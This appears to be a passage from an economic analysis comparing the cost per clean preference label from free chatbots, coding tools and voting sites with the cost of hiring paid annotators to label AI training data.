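For a chatbot as large as ChatGPT, collecting data from users is very likely worthwhile. If OpenAI wants 100,000 side-by-side choices and 30% of users make one when asked, it has to generate about 333,000 extra answers, which would cost around $2,800 even at 0.85 cents each. Buying 100,000 comparisons from paid raters at $2 each would cost $200,000. Users' choices are noisier and may favour flattery, but OpenAI could discard most of them and still save money.

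Fixed costs matter more than computing costs. If privacy filters, secure storage and legal work cost $50 million a year, they would add 50 cents to the cost of each label for a company that collects 100 million useful labels in that year, and $50 for one that collects 1 million. Large companies can spread these costs over more labels than small ones can.

A start-up that serves 100,000 free answers a day at $0.002 each spends $73,000 a year. If we assume it gets 36,500 ratings in that time, they are worth about 5,800 clean labels. The same money would buy the equivalent of about 16,600 clean labels from annotators, and the start-up could choose the subjects. A start-up that wants data and has no other use for free users would do better to hire annotators.

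A free general chatbot is therefore a reasonable source of data for a company that already has advertising income or subscribers to gain, but collecting data is a poor reason to start one.

### A coding tool

Data can justify a much larger share of a coding tool's cost, because almost every use produces a reaction. If showing an autocomplete suggestion costs 0.2 cents and the programmer always accepts or ignores it, then q is 1. With 30% noise, the equivalent of one clean label costs 1.25 cents. Even if only one paid-for answer in ten became a visible suggestion, it would cost 12.5 cents.

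An agent is more expensive to run. If a session costs 50 cents and half of all sessions give a usable verdict, the formula gives $6.25 at the same noise level, still well below the assumed $37.50 for one expert comparison. The programmer using the agent also already knows what the code is supposed to do.

The formula accounts only for random errors, not for flaws that programmers overlook. Synthetic tasks with automatic tests, which Cursor uses heavily, are also an alternative to user data.

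Real sessions with a coding tool show which tasks programmers use it for and whether they accept the results. A company could reasonably make a new coding feature free for a while to collect this information. It has less reason to keep the tool free permanently, because programmers who find it useful may pay for it, and paying users will produce the same data.

### A product run only for its data

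If a product has no subscribers or advertising, the value of its data has to cover all of its costs. A general chatbot with optional thumbs ratings is a poor source of data on those terms, because its labels cost $12.50 per clean equivalent. That is more than paid comparisons cost, even before the company spends anything on finding users.

A voting site does much better, because people go there to compare answers. If two answers from leading models cost a cent each and half of all pairs get a vote, each vote costs four cents in computing. Yupp's scratch cards usually paid between nothing and 25 cents, and an assumed average of 12.5 cents brings the total to 16.5 cents per vote. At 30% noise, that is $1.03 per clean equivalent, less than a quarter of the assumed price of paid labels.

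Yupp closed despite its low cost per label. A low cost doesn't help a company that can't find enough buyers, and cheap AI feedback limits what buyers will pay for people's general opinions. Sales also have to cover staff and software. If those cost a site $10 million a year and it made 50 cents on each clean equivalent, it would have to sell 20 million clean equivalents a year to cover them.

This kind of business can work if it sells something AI developers cannot easily make themselves, such as Arena's independent comparisons between competitors. A developer that wants only training labels would usually do better to hire annotators for a defined task, or to ask a few questions in a product people already use.
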